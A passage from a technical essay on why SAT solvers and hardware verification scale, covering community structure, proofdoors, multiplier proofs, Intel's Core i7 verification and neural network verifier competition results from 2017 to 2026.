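That figure is not comparable with the 0.29 for industrial formulas. Li and colleagues fitted one model to all the classes together, and such a model can predict long solving times by identifying random formulas, even if it captures nothing about how industrial formulas differ from one another. Zulkoski and colleagues noted that an earlier study of communities, which reported better predictions than theirs, differed from their own partly in mixing classes this way. Li and colleagues also varied their measures in artificial formulas and found that formulas whose smallest communities were larger took longer to solve, which is better evidence that community structure affects solving time.

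They call a measure correlative if it takes typical values in industrial formulas and tracks solving time, and rigorous if good values guarantee a fast solution. They judged that no measure proposed by then was both strongly correlative and strongly rigorous for a large share of industrial formulas. Treewidth is rigorous but does not track solving time, while modularity tracks it to some extent without guaranteeing a fast solution.

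### Modular formulas can be hard

Mull and colleagues proved that no such guarantee is possible for modularity unless P = NP. The core of the proof combines 100 copies of any hard formula, each with its own variables, into one formula. Each copy forms a group with a hundredth of the edges and a hundredth of the edge ends, so Q = 100 × (1/100 - 1/10,000) = 0.99. The combined formula has nearly perfect community structure, and it is satisfiable exactly when the original is. An extra step extends the result to several other measures of community structure.

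These formulas are artificial, so they leave open whether modular formulas are easy on average. To test this, Mull and colleagues studied random formulas in which a chosen share of the clauses stays inside communities. They proved that if the number of communities grows more slowly than the tenth root of the number of variables, the unsatisfiable formulas almost always require exponentially long resolution proofs, which makes every CDCL solver slow on them. In experiments on formulas with an expected modularity of at least 0.8, the running time of the solver MiniSat grew exponentially even with many more communities than the theorem covers.

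The experiments also showed some benefit from community structure. Formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long to solve as formulas with 3,000 variables when the communities in both had around 270 variables, so running time depended mostly on community size. Mull and colleagues add that structure might slow the exponential growth in solving time without removing it, in which case industrial formulas are below the size at which solving times rise steeply.

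### Small formulas that defeat the same solvers

Random formulas are the standard example of formulas that are hard even when small. In random 3-SAT, every clause consists of three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. As clauses are added, the formula goes from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.25 clauses per variable, and solving times peak near that point. Unsatisfiable random formulas have, with high probability, only exponentially long resolution proofs, so better branching or restarts cannot make a CDCL solver fast on them. Zulkoski and colleagues had to take their random formulas for comparison from old competitions, because those in recent ones were too difficult for CDCL solvers.

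Cryptographic formulas are harder to reconcile with the idea that solvers succeed because of human design. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a message into a short string of bits, and a preimage problem asks for a message that gives a particular string. Li and colleagues included such problems for SHA-1 and SHA-256 in their tests. In their slides on the same work, they group cryptographic formulas with random and crafted ones, in contrast to the industrial formulas that solvers handle. Yet people designed these hash functions, which consist of ordinary logic gates and repeat a similar round of operations many times. The designers intended to make preimages hard to find. Orderly construction is therefore not enough to make a formula easy, and the designers' aims also matter.

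### Proofdoors

Mull and colleagues suggested in 2016 that someone study families of industrial formulas of growing size to see whether solvers avoid exponential growth. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, using 766 circuits from a hardware model checking contest. For each circuit, they generated a formula for every number of steps from 1 to 100. They solved the formulas with the core of CaDiCaL, without preprocessing, inprocessing or clause deletion.

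Solving time grew linearly with formula size for 333 circuits, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148, with 17 unclassified. With a solver that does not learn clauses, it grew linearly for only 169 and exponentially for 236, so clause learning changes how solving time grows rather than just reducing it by a constant factor. But even with clause learning, solving time grew exponentially for about a fifth of the circuits. These classifications come from curves fitted over a limited range of formula sizes, so they do not prove how solving time grows outside that range.

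None of the older measures separated the linear families from the exponential ones. Both had high modularity and about the same ratio of clauses to variables. Zhang and colleagues say that these formulas also have small treewidth, so algorithms based on treewidth would take linear time on every family, whereas CDCL solvers do not.

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, give formulas of the same type as an example of large width. Both statements can be true if the treewidth of a circuit's formulas is already large for a single step but stops growing as steps are added. In that case, the running time of the treewidth algorithms would grow linearly with the number of steps, but they would still be too slow to use.

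Singh and colleagues propose a different kind of explanation, based on the solver's reasoning as well as the formula's graph. Once a solver has dealt with the first ten steps of a circuit, it no longer needs every clause about them. A summary is enough if it follows from those steps, contradicts the later ones, and uses only variables that the two parts share. Logicians call such a summary an interpolant. A proofdoor divides an unsatisfiable formula into a sequence of chunks, with an interpolant at each border that follows from the previous interpolant and the chunk in between.

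The size of the summaries determines how useful this is. Let the formula have n variables and k chunks, let each interpolant have at most c clauses, and let each of those clauses depend on at most s clauses of the previous interpolant. Let w be the largest pathwidth of any chunk, where pathwidth is a relative of treewidth that measures how far a graph is from being a path. Singh and colleagues prove that the formula then has a resolution proof whose size is at most proportional to

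n · 3^(w+s) · k · c.

If w + s equals the base-2 logarithm of n, the factor 3^(w+s) is about n^1.6. With k and c no larger than n, the whole proof has size at most about n^4.6, which is polynomial. If w + s grows in proportion to n, the bound is exponential. The accompanying theorem about solvers assumes an idealized solver that always makes the right decisions. Singh and colleagues also prove that a poor choice of chunks can make the interpolants exponentially large even when a better choice for the same formula would keep them small.

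Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on their linear and exponential families. As the number of steps grew, the interpolants stayed below a constant size in many linear families but grew exponentially in most exponential ones. They also checked whether the solver's learned clauses served the same function as each interpolant, in the right order. Among the families where the check finished, this held for 102 of 133 linear families and 7 of 18 exponential ones with one method of computing interpolants, and for 41 of 48 linear families and 3 of 4 exponential ones with another. Most of the checks on exponential families ran out of time, so the order of learning provides little evidence, and support for the idea comes mainly from the interpolants' size.

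Even the evidence on interpolant size needs careful reading. The first method extracts interpolants from a proof that another program has found, and a long proof tends to give a large interpolant. A large interpolant may therefore show little more than that the formula was hard to refute. The second method avoids this problem by computing the strongest possible interpolant, which doesn't depend on a proof, but it succeeded for only 60 linear and 28 exponential families. Zhang and colleagues sampled at most three interpolants per border and acknowledge that they could have missed small ones.

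Their simplest experiment may be the most informative. They took formulas from linear families, shuffled the order of the clauses and of the literals within them, and occasionally reversed a sign. Average solving time rose by 738 per cent. Shuffling does not change a formula's graph, so treewidth and modularity stay the same and cannot account for the slowdown. It probably happens because CaDiCaL's first decisions depend on the order in which variables appear in the formula, and model checking tools write the steps down in sequence. These formulas are therefore easy partly because of how a program happened to write them.

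Goldberg (2026), in *On Structure-Aware SAT Solving*, doubts that solvers exploit the structure of formulas to any great extent. Goldberg attributes their success instead to following the structure of resolution proofs. Any such proof advances by producing new clauses that make older ones unnecessary, and solvers do this by branching on recent conflicts. The resulting proof may still be long. For example, when comparing two similar circuits, a short proof would relate their internal points from the inputs to the outputs, but CDCL solvers do not find it unaided. Singh and colleagues cite a related theorem that finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard even when one exists.

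### What this means for forecasts about networks

If researchers agreed on a measurable cause of easiness, they could compute it for a network verification problem and predict whether verifiers will scale. The current measures would not support a reliable prediction. Each neuron in a fully connected network depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so with 1,000 neurons in a layer, the constraint graph has a treewidth of at least 1,000. This is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because Mateescu found industrial formulas with high treewidth that a solver finished quickly. High modularity in a network verifier's clauses would be equally weak evidence that the problem is easy, since hard formulas can also be highly modular.

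Proofdoors suggest a better question: how much information about one layer must a verifier keep to reason about the next? In the earlier network with two neurons, the separate ranges of h1 and h2 were too weak to prove y ≤ 2, but the single fact h1 + h2 ≤ 2 would have been enough. Whether trained networks have short summaries of this kind is an open question. The hardware results cannot answer it, because they cover only one type of formula. It would also be hard to answer in advance, because finding small proofdoors is NP-hard.

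A forecast therefore has to rest on how verifiers themselves perform as problems grow. A single benchmark score is not enough, because problem families whose solving times grow linearly and exponentially can look alike at small sizes. Following the approach of Zhang and colleagues, researchers could take many trained networks, enlarge the input region or the network in regular steps, and record how solving time grows for each. The hardware results in that study also show that SAT solvers do not scale well on every circuit, so verifiers could match their success without scaling well on every network.

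## Processors and multipliers: how far hardware proofs depend on design

If hardware proofs succeed because engineers design circuits to be checked, records of real projects should show it. Intel's Core i7 processor is a good first case because its verification team published how much work the proofs took, what people had to supply, and which bugs got through.

### The Core i7 execution cluster

A processor core translates each program instruction into smaller steps called microinstructions, and its execution cluster carries out their computations. In the Core i7, the cluster handled more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, describe how Intel made proof the main check on this cluster. The team kept simulation for early checks and some stress tests but dropped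 coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list the interesting scenarios and run random inputs until they have covered most of them.

Testing could never have covered the cluster fully. One floating-point instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2^160 possible inputs. Simulations of the whole chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second, so all the simulation a large server farm did before manufacture equaled a few minutes of running the finished processor.

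The proofs compared the circuit with a specification that the team wrote by hand for every microinstruction. For each operation op, and each port through which the processor could issue it, the team proved a statement of the form

assumptions ⇒ result = spec(op, source data)

for all possible behaviours of the circuit. Two volumes of architecture manuals gave them a starting point. The specifications that took the most effort were for internal operations that the manuals did not cover.

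The main method was symbolic simulation, in which each wire carries a formula over the inputs instead of the 0 or 1 it carries in ordinary simulation, so a single run covers every combination of input values. Intel's tool stored these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are explained below. The best-known proofs in hardware verification therefore relied less on SAT solvers than one would expect from the analogy with neural networks.

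Direct simulation was enough for most microinstructions, but people had to break the harder ones into smaller problems. For floating-point addition, the team split the inputs into cases and simulated each case separately. They had to split multiplication into successive stages and prove each one, and to split division and square root according to the algorithm's iterations.

Many of the proofs assumed facts about the cluster's internal state, so people also had to supply an invariant to justify those facts. An invariant is a condition that holds after the chip starts up and that every clock cycle preserves. Suppose a proof needs register z to always be 0, and in each cycle z copies register y while y keeps its value. Both start at 0. The condition "z = 0" is always true, but it fails as an invariant because a cycle that starts with z = 0 and y = 1 ends with z = 1. The stronger condition "y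 = 0 and z = 0" works because every cycle preserves it. Finding enough extra conditions for a real design is difficult, and the Core i7 invariant had roughly 800 parts. Kaivola and colleagues call this skill "still something of a black art" and name the task as one of the team's two hardest, along with predicting how the decision diagrams would behave.

The effort took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at any time. That is comparable to a testing team for a similar cluster, and small compared with a typical new processor project, which involves more than 500 engineers for two to three years. But Intel had been verifying floating-point units since the Pentium Pro, and the team reused code and strategies from earlier projects.

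Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the lowest number for any cluster of the design. Full-chip testing caught two more that the proofs should have found. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses to incorrect specifications, even though the team had manuals and engineers to consult, and the other two to proofs that were not finished in time.

### How equivalence checking works

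The Core i7 proofs covered the design as engineers had written it in code. Intel then used equivalence checking to check that the lower-level schematics matched that code. This needs far less human help and relies heavily on SAT solvers. Biere (2024) says in a talk that industry has used equivalence checking widely for more than twenty years and that Siemens, Cadence and Synopsys provide tools for it.

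The checker first builds a miter, which outputs 1 if the two designs ever disagree. It could hand the whole miter to a SAT solver, but on large circuits that often fails. Instead, checkers look for internal points where the designs agree, a technique called sweeping. Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2006), describe a method that alternates sweeping with attempts on the output, and Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024), in *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, still treat SAT sweeping as the basis of the state of the art. The steps are:

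1. Simulate both designs on random inputs and group the internal points that always had the same value.
2. Starting near the inputs, ask a SAT solver whether two points in a group can ever differ. If they can, the solver returns an input that separates them, and simulating that input may break up other false matches too.
3. If they cannot differ, merge them into one point, so that later questions about the circuit become simpler.
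4. When the sweep reaches the outputs, ask whether they can differ.

Three small circuits show when this works. Each outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs a, b, c and d are 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 when its two inputs differ.

- Circuit P computes p1 = a ⊕ b, p2 = p1 ⊕ c and p3 = p2 ⊕ d.
- Circuit Q computes q1, q2 and q3 in the same order, but an optimizer has replaced every ⊕ with other gates. For example, q1 = (a or b) and not (a and b).
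- Circuit R starts from the other end, with r1 = d ⊕ c, r2 = r1 ⊕ b and r3 = r2 ⊕ a.

To compare P with Q, the checker first proves that p1 = q1, which involves only the four combinations of a and b. It then merges p1 and q1 and compares p2 with q2. Both are now functions of p1 and c, so there are again only four combinations. The same is true of p3 and q3. With 64 inputs, the checker would need 63 such comparisons, while there would be 2^64 input combinations.

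For P and R, by contrast, one simulation rules out every match between internal points. On the input with a = 1 and everything else 0, p1 and p2 are 1 while r1 and r2 are 0. The sweep therefore leaves the SAT solver with its original problem of comparing the outputs. That doesn't matter with only four inputs, but in a longer chain the solver would have to prove the outputs equal without any internal matches.

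A short argument does exist:

p3 = p2 ⊕ d = p1 ⊕ r1 = a ⊕ r2 = r3.

Each equality follows from the definitions of one or two gates, and the pattern extends to any number of inputs. But the pattern depends on combinations such as p1 ⊕ r1, which neither circuit computes at any point, so a checker that looks only for equal points in the two circuits cannot find it.

In practice most comparisons resemble P and Q, because designs usually change in small steps and the checker compares the versions before and after each step. Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues (2002) note in *Robust boolean reasoning for equivalence checking and functional property verification* that miters are redundant by construction, since they contain the same function twice. The solver's success on these problems therefore depends on having a second circuit that resembles the first. A trained network comes without one, although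 researchers have built miters from pairs of binarized networks.

### Why multipliers are difficult

Decision diagrams settle the comparison of P with R immediately. A binary decision diagram is a graph that evaluates a function by testing one input after another in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. Two circuits that compute the same function have the same diagram for a given order, however differently they are built. For the odd-number function, the diagram needs only about two nodes per input because it only has to record whether the count so far is odd.

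Bryant introduced these diagrams in 1986 in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, and acknowledged that some functions need exponentially large ones, though many functions used in practice do not. Multiplication is used in practice but does need them. The lower bounds in Bryant (1991), *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, imply that a diagram for the middle output bit alone grows exponentially with the number of bits in the factors, whatever order it tests the inputs in. This explains why Intel's team could not simply simulate the multiplication instructions.

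SAT solvers avoid that obstacle because a formula for a multiplier grows only with the square of the bit-width. An n-bit multiplier computes n² partial products, each the AND of one bit from each factor, and adds them with the right weights. An array multiplier adds them row by row. A Wallace tree reduces groups of three rows in parallel, which is faster. The two designs compute the same partial products but add them in different orders, as P and R do, so most of their internal sums differ.

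A multiplier's design can have a very large effect on a solver. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared one optimized 64-bit multiplier with several correct reference multipliers. In the first test, the reference multipliers differed only in the final adder, which adds the last two rows of partial products.

| Final adder of the reference multiplier | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Brent–Kung, the type in the tested circuit | 3 |
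| Ripple-carry | 3 |
| Ladner–Fischer | 33 |
| Kogge–Stone | 232 |
| Carry look-ahead | 5,083 |

In every comparison, the circuits computed exactly the same function. A mismatched reference was sometimes harmless and sometimes made the check more than a thousand times slower. In a second test, the references summed the partial products in a different way. The check took 4 seconds with the matching reference and timed out with the other three.

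Two decades of progress on solvers have helped little with multipliers. In *Split-BDD Multiplier Verification Benchmarks*, Biere, Konrad and colleagues (2025) submitted 27 multiplier problems, with bit-widths from 16 to 48, to the 2025 SAT competition. Kissat, an award-winning modern solver, solved 10 of them within an hour. MiniSat, which dates from the early 2000s, solved the same 10 slightly faster. The problems came from a method that combines decision diagrams with SAT, so they are not plain miters, but solvers have improved much more on other industrial formulas.

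Human design is not enough to make a circuit easy to verify. Multipliers are better evidence of this than hash functions, because nobody designed multipliers to be hard. They have a regular layout, well-understood parts and a one-line specification, but general-purpose solvers still fail to verify them at bit-widths that ordinary processors use.

### Proofs with polynomials

The methods that work best on multipliers use algebra instead of clauses. They treat each bit as a number that is 0 or 1 and each gate as a polynomial, so that "x and y" becomes xy and x ⊕ y becomes x + y - 2xy. The verifier starts with the sum of the output bits, weighted by powers of two, and subtracts the product it should equal. It then works backwards, replacing each gate's output with that gate's polynomial until only the inputs remain. The circuit is correct exactly when all the terms cancel.

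A multiplier for two-bit numbers shows why the cancellation works. Let the factors be 2a1 + a0 and 2b1 + b0. The lowest output bit, o0, is a0b0. Two half adders compute the other three output bits. Each half adder takes two bits x and y and outputs a sum bit s = x ⊕ y and a carry bit c = xy. The first adds a1b0 and a0b1, giving o1 and a carry k. The second adds a1b1 and k, giving o2 and o3.

For any half adder,

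2c + s = 2xy + (x + y - 2xy) = x + y.

The verifier can use this rule twice. It turns 8·o3 + 4·o2 into 4·a1b1 + 4k, and then 4k + 2·o1 into 2·a1b0 + 2·a0b1. The weighted output is now

4·a1b1 + 2·a1b0 + 2·a0b1 + a0b0 = (2a1 + a0)(2b1 + b0),

which is the required product.

If the verifier does not recognize a half adder, it has to expand the sum bit s and the carry bit c separately, and the terms may not cancel later. It also keeps terms that contain both s and c, although these are always zero because s and c are never both 1. In a large multiplier, such terms can accumulate until the polynomial no longer fits in memory. Current tools therefore search the circuit for half adders and full adders, which add three bits, before they start.

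Logic optimization hides these adders. Software rewrites the gates to make the circuit smaller or faster, sharing logic between neighbouring parts without preserving the boundaries between adders. Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, measured how much this hinders verification on 310 different 64-bit multipliers, before and after two standard optimization scripts, resyn3 and dc2. Each verification tool had up to 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per circuit.

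| Tool | Solved as generated | Solved after resyn3 | Solved after dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMulet | 243 | 23 | 7 |
| RevSCA | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |

This comparison is close to a controlled experiment on structure, because only the arrangement of gates changes while the function, bit-width and specification stay the same. AMulet depends on finding the boundary of the final adder and fails on nearly all the optimized circuits. The other tools look for smaller pieces or choose the order of substitution more carefully, and optimization affects them far less. The amount of usable structure therefore depends on the verifier as well as the circuit. Researchers have similarly rewritten trained networks to make them harder to verify.

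Arisca also shows how much trial and error is still involved. It runs several configurations in parallel, and none was fastest on more than 82 of the 310 original circuits.

ReVEAL, a system by Chen and colleagues, verifies an optimized multiplier by first using a neural network to predict which architecture the circuit had before optimization. It then picks a multiplier of that type from a library that AMulet has already verified, and uses SAT sweeping to check whether the two circuits are equivalent. ReVEAL solved 255 of 256 optimized multipliers with 64 or 128 bits, while DynPhaseOrderOpt solved 191 under the same limits. A wrong prediction can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the SAT check compares the circuits themselves.

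### Short proofs that solvers do not find

SAT solvers may do badly on multipliers because no short resolution proofs exist, or because short proofs exist but the solvers fail to find them. Armin Biere conjectured in 2016 that even basic properties of multipliers, such as xy = yx, need exponentially long resolution proofs. At the time, no known technique could check xy = yx, written as clauses, for numbers longer than 16 bits.

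*Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2017) disproved the conjecture. Beame and Liew constructed polynomial-size resolution proofs for every identity in which each term multiplies at most two numbers, including xy = yx and x(y + z) = xy + xz. This holds for array multipliers and two other common types, and for Wallace trees the proofs are only slightly longer than polynomial. The proofs divide the multiplier into narrow strips of neighbouring columns and rule out an error in each strip. Beame and Liew hoped that better heuristics could enable solvers to find such proofs.

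Liew (2026) reports in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* that, in later experiments, CDCL solvers did not find the proofs on standard multipliers even with substantial guidance. The proofs are also large. The best known size for xy = yx on n-bit numbers grows in proportion to n^6 log n, and for n = 64 the factor n^6 alone is about 69 billion. Liew conjectures that no resolution proofs of these identities grow more slowly.

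For associativity, the property that (xy)z = x(yz), short resolution proofs do not exist at all. Liew proved this in October 2026, crediting the main ideas of the proof to the model GPT-5.6-Sol. The formula is a miter of two circuits with two multipliers each. The proof fixes x and z so that most of their bits are 0 and leaves some bits of y free. What remains contains a hidden matching problem: pair up m + 1 points with m partners, using only certain allowed links. This is impossible, but for suitable sets of links every resolution proof of that fact is exponentially long in m. Hiding the problem takes about m^4 log m bits, so the proof of associativity needs at least

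2^(C · (n/log n)^(1/4))

steps for some constant C > 0. The theorem covers array multipliers and Wallace trees but leaves some other types open.

This bound shows that better heuristics will not remove the exponential growth as long as the solver's reasoning amounts to resolution. It does not explain why solvers fail on 64-bit multipliers, because with C = 1 and n = 64 it gives fewer than four steps.

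Other kinds of reasoning may not have this limitation. Polynomial methods can prove associativity in a number of steps proportional to n² if the claim is only that the two results are equal as whole numbers. Most bit-vector solvers, which use SAT solvers to reason about machine arithmetic, avoid the problem by rewriting products into a standard order before producing any clauses. The SAT solver then never has to prove that the order does not matter. Neural network verifiers also do arithmetic outside the clauses when they compute bounds, but neither the short proofs nor the lower bound for resolution applies to them directly.

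### Whether designers adapted to the tools

The Core i7 does not fit the strong version of the claim that hardware was designed for verification. Intel's designers wrote highly optimized code, often to the point of being "almost wrong", and Kaivola and colleagues say that formal verification "has often little influence over design style or decisions". They describe no unit that designers rewrote to suit the proofs. The Core i7 also switches off the clocks of idle parts to save power, which made the proofs harder because many simple facts about its state no longer hold automatically. This accounts for much of the size of the 800-part invariant.

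According to *Chips with Confidence*, a set of slides on verification at Intel, the company has gone beyond the Core i7 and applied such proofs to virtually all the arithmetic units in its processors and graphics chips, and Centaur, IBM and AMD have used similar approaches. Intel formed its research group on the subject in early 1995, a few months after the discovery of a division bug in the Pentium. That expensive error created the demand for proofs, and the verifiers then had to work with the designs they were given.

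There is better evidence that verification restricts how engineers can later change a design. Li, Li and Xu point out that VeSCMul, a method for proving multipliers correct, works only if the boundaries between modules survive optimization. Standard equivalence checking compares the logic between registers, and it needs the registers in two versions of a design to correspond. Engineers who move logic across registers need a harder kind of check, which gives them a reason to avoid such changes. Researchers have also proposed giving a processor a small checker that tests each result before the processor commits to it, so that only the checker would need a formal proof. These conditions and proposals don't establish how often teams give up speed or chip area to make a proof possible.

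The Core i7 verification team did most of the adaptation they documented. They wrote the specifications, found the invariant, chose the cases and built up a stock of strategies over several projects. But they depended on features that the design had for reasons other than verification. The cluster had a clean, documented interface because hundreds of engineers had to work on the chip at the same time. Manuals existed because software had to run on each new generation. When the team needed to know why a circuit worked, they could ask its designers.

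Hardware proofs therefore required someone to understand the circuit's parts well enough to say what each one did, even if the designers never intended the circuit to be verified. The automated multiplier tools depend on this understanding too. Arisca can search for half adders because engineers have built multipliers from them for decades, and ReVEAL's library contains 64 reference multipliers for each bit-width because the common architectures are few and well known. A tool for trained networks would first have to discover which parts to look for.

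## What verifiers can prove about trained networks, 2017 to 2026

Most neural network verifiers try to bound a network's output directly from its weights, without identifying meaningful parts of the network. Competition results show what this approach can prove, and researchers can compare old and new tools on one set of small networks that has been in use since 2017.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

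ACAS Xu is the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied with Reluplex. The benchmark based on it has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and the lowest of five outputs determines which turn the system advises. Verifiers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 queries.

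Early verifiers took seconds to days per query, and some queries never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, each decided all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They agreed that 139 of the properties hold and 47 fail. A query that once took a day would be at least 700 times faster if it finished within that limit. Most runs took a few seconds. One of the harder queries took α,β-CROWN 4 seconds, Vibecheck 8 and PyRAT 25.

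Some of that gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor (GPU). The competition does not run old verifiers on new machines, so its results cannot separate the effect of better hardware from the effect of better software. The time-leap experiment did separate them for SAT.

The networks have also stayed the same size since 2017, so the benchmark measures progress on a fixed problem, not how running time grows with network size. Because the networks have only five inputs, a verifier can split the input region into small boxes, as PyRAT does on small problems. Images have too many inputs for this.

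### How verifiers tighten their bounds

The best tools in the 2026 competition combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. The winner was α,β-CROWN. It had also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The α and β in its name stand for two sets of numbers that it optimizes.

Each α is the slope of a line that bounds a ReLU from below. For an unstable neuron with input z, the two ends of z's range determine the line above the ReLU, but the lower bound ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every α from 0 to 1. The best slope depends on the rest of the network.

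Take a network with one neuron and a connection that skips it, as in the residual networks used for images:

y = ReLU(x) - x/2, with x between -1 and 1.

This equals |x|/2, so its minimum is 0. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives

y ≥ αx - x/2 = (α - 1/2)x ≥ -|α - 1/2|.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the verifier can prove only y ≥ -1/2. With α = 1/2 it proves the exact bound, y ≥ 0, without splitting the neuron into cases. It can find this slope by gradient ascent, changing α in small steps that improve the bound. For example, raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 improves the bound from -0.3 to -0.2. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so the result is still correct if it stops early, though less precise. In a large network each unstable neuron has its own slopes, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them together, including the slopes used to compute bounds on earlier layers.

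The β's apply after a split. Suppose the verifier considers the case in which the neuron is active, so that y = x/2 and x ≥ 0. If it ignores the constraint x ≥ 0, it gets only y ≥ -1/2. But for any β ≥ 0, subtracting βx cannot raise the value where x ≥ 0, so in this case

y ≥ x/2 - βx.

With β = 1/2 the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which proves y ≥ 0. In this example the verifier could have shortened the range of x instead of using the multiplier, but the multiplier also works deep in a network, where the same kind of constraint involves a combination of many inputs.

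Both optimizations use the same operations as training a network, mainly matrix multiplications and gradients, so GPUs can bound a large batch of cases at once. A network verifier does far more arithmetic on each case than a CDCL solver does at each point of its search. The verifier relies on the resulting bound to settle the case, while the solver relies on clauses learned from conflicts.

Of the four leading tools in 2026, only NeuralSAT is built around clause learning, and it ranked fourth, down from second in 2025. So although the progress since 2017 is good evidence that trained networks have structure that verifiers can use, it is weak evidence that the methods behind SAT solvers' success carry over.

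SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, shows how much splitting helps. It searches for a counterexample and then computes optimized bounds once, without splitting. In the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. It ran without a GPU, which may account for part of the gap. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. A simple attack thus finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, but most of the proofs need more than one round of bounds.

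Verifiers can also reduce the number of cases. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain a violation. The team reports that this cut problem size and running time by more than half for proofs that a neural controller keeps a system stable (Kaulen and colleagues).

### Larger networks

The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, where an instance is one property of one network with a time limit. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, by finding a proof or a counterexample. That figure slightly overstates what the tools can do, because 1,080 of the instances come from a single benchmark of networks with 128 hidden neurons, and the two best tools decided all of those. Scores on individual benchmarks vary much more. The table gives the share of instances that each of three tools decided.

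| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 94.8% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
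| Hard instances from certified training | not listed | 3,072 or more | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

The number of parameters predicts these scores poorly. PyRAT decided 15 of 18 instances on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 8 of 80 on a drone controller with 275 parameters. The two best tools did much worse on transformers with 70,000 parameters than on VGG-16.

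The difficulty of verification depends less on a network's size than on how many neurons the allowed inputs leave unstable and how loose the bounds on those neurons are. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, so most values inside the network can move very little and few neurons should be unstable. The 138 million weights then mainly determine how much memory and time each round of bounds takes. The controller's properties, by contrast, cover whole ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states.

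Difficulty can also rise abruptly, as it did on VGG-16. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in under 30 seconds each, but the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, against an average limit of 1,200 seconds per instance. It might well have failed to decide slightly harder properties in time.

The transformers are difficult to verify for another reason. Their attention layers multiply computed values by one another and turn the results into weights with an exponential function, whereas each neuron in a ReLU network applies a function with a single bend. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had already made these networks easier to verify by giving them only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and a simpler kind of normalization than usual. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. Each property allows every input value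 to change by up to 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

The table leaves out this benchmark's result for a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 instances at about one second each, including 77 that α,β-CROWN could not decide in 100 seconds. These answers deserve little weight because the competition detects a false proof when some tool produces a counterexample, and the proposers had removed the instances for which a strong attack could find one. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, where counterexamples were available, ACT received penalties for ten answers.

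### How the instances are chosen

Anyone can propose a benchmark, but many proposals come from the teams that build the verifiers. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. The rules normally allow six hours for a whole benchmark, so time limits per instance are short. They average 30 seconds on one benchmark and are 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks. SAT solvers get 5,000 seconds per formula in their own competition.

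Several benchmarks also leave out easy instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark omits every image on which CROWN, the unoptimized predecessor of α,β-CROWN, can prove robustness. The winner's 80 per cent therefore covers only the remaining images, and its score on randomly chosen images would be higher.

The selection is even stronger in the benchmark from certified training, which uses networks that developers trained to be easier to verify. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each property. The verifier decided about 95 per cent of them and timed out on the rest. For each network, the proposer then picked seven properties that the verifier had decided, at various speeds, and three on which it had timed out. α,β-CROWN had therefore already timed out on 18 of the benchmark's 60 instances, which makes its score of 38, or 63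 per cent, much less surprising.

The results would look worse if the properties covered more of the input space. Most are local, and those that cover all or much of the input space appear mainly for networks with few inputs. In one benchmark, tools must determine whether a safety condition holds over the entire bounded state space of a control system. Three tools decided all 12 instances, but these systems have only two to six state variables.

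The benchmarks change each year, so overall scores cannot measure progress over time. The organizers have suggested scoring some fixed benchmarks designed to measure it. ACAS Xu comes closest to such a benchmark, but the leading tools now solve all of it.

### Answers without certificates

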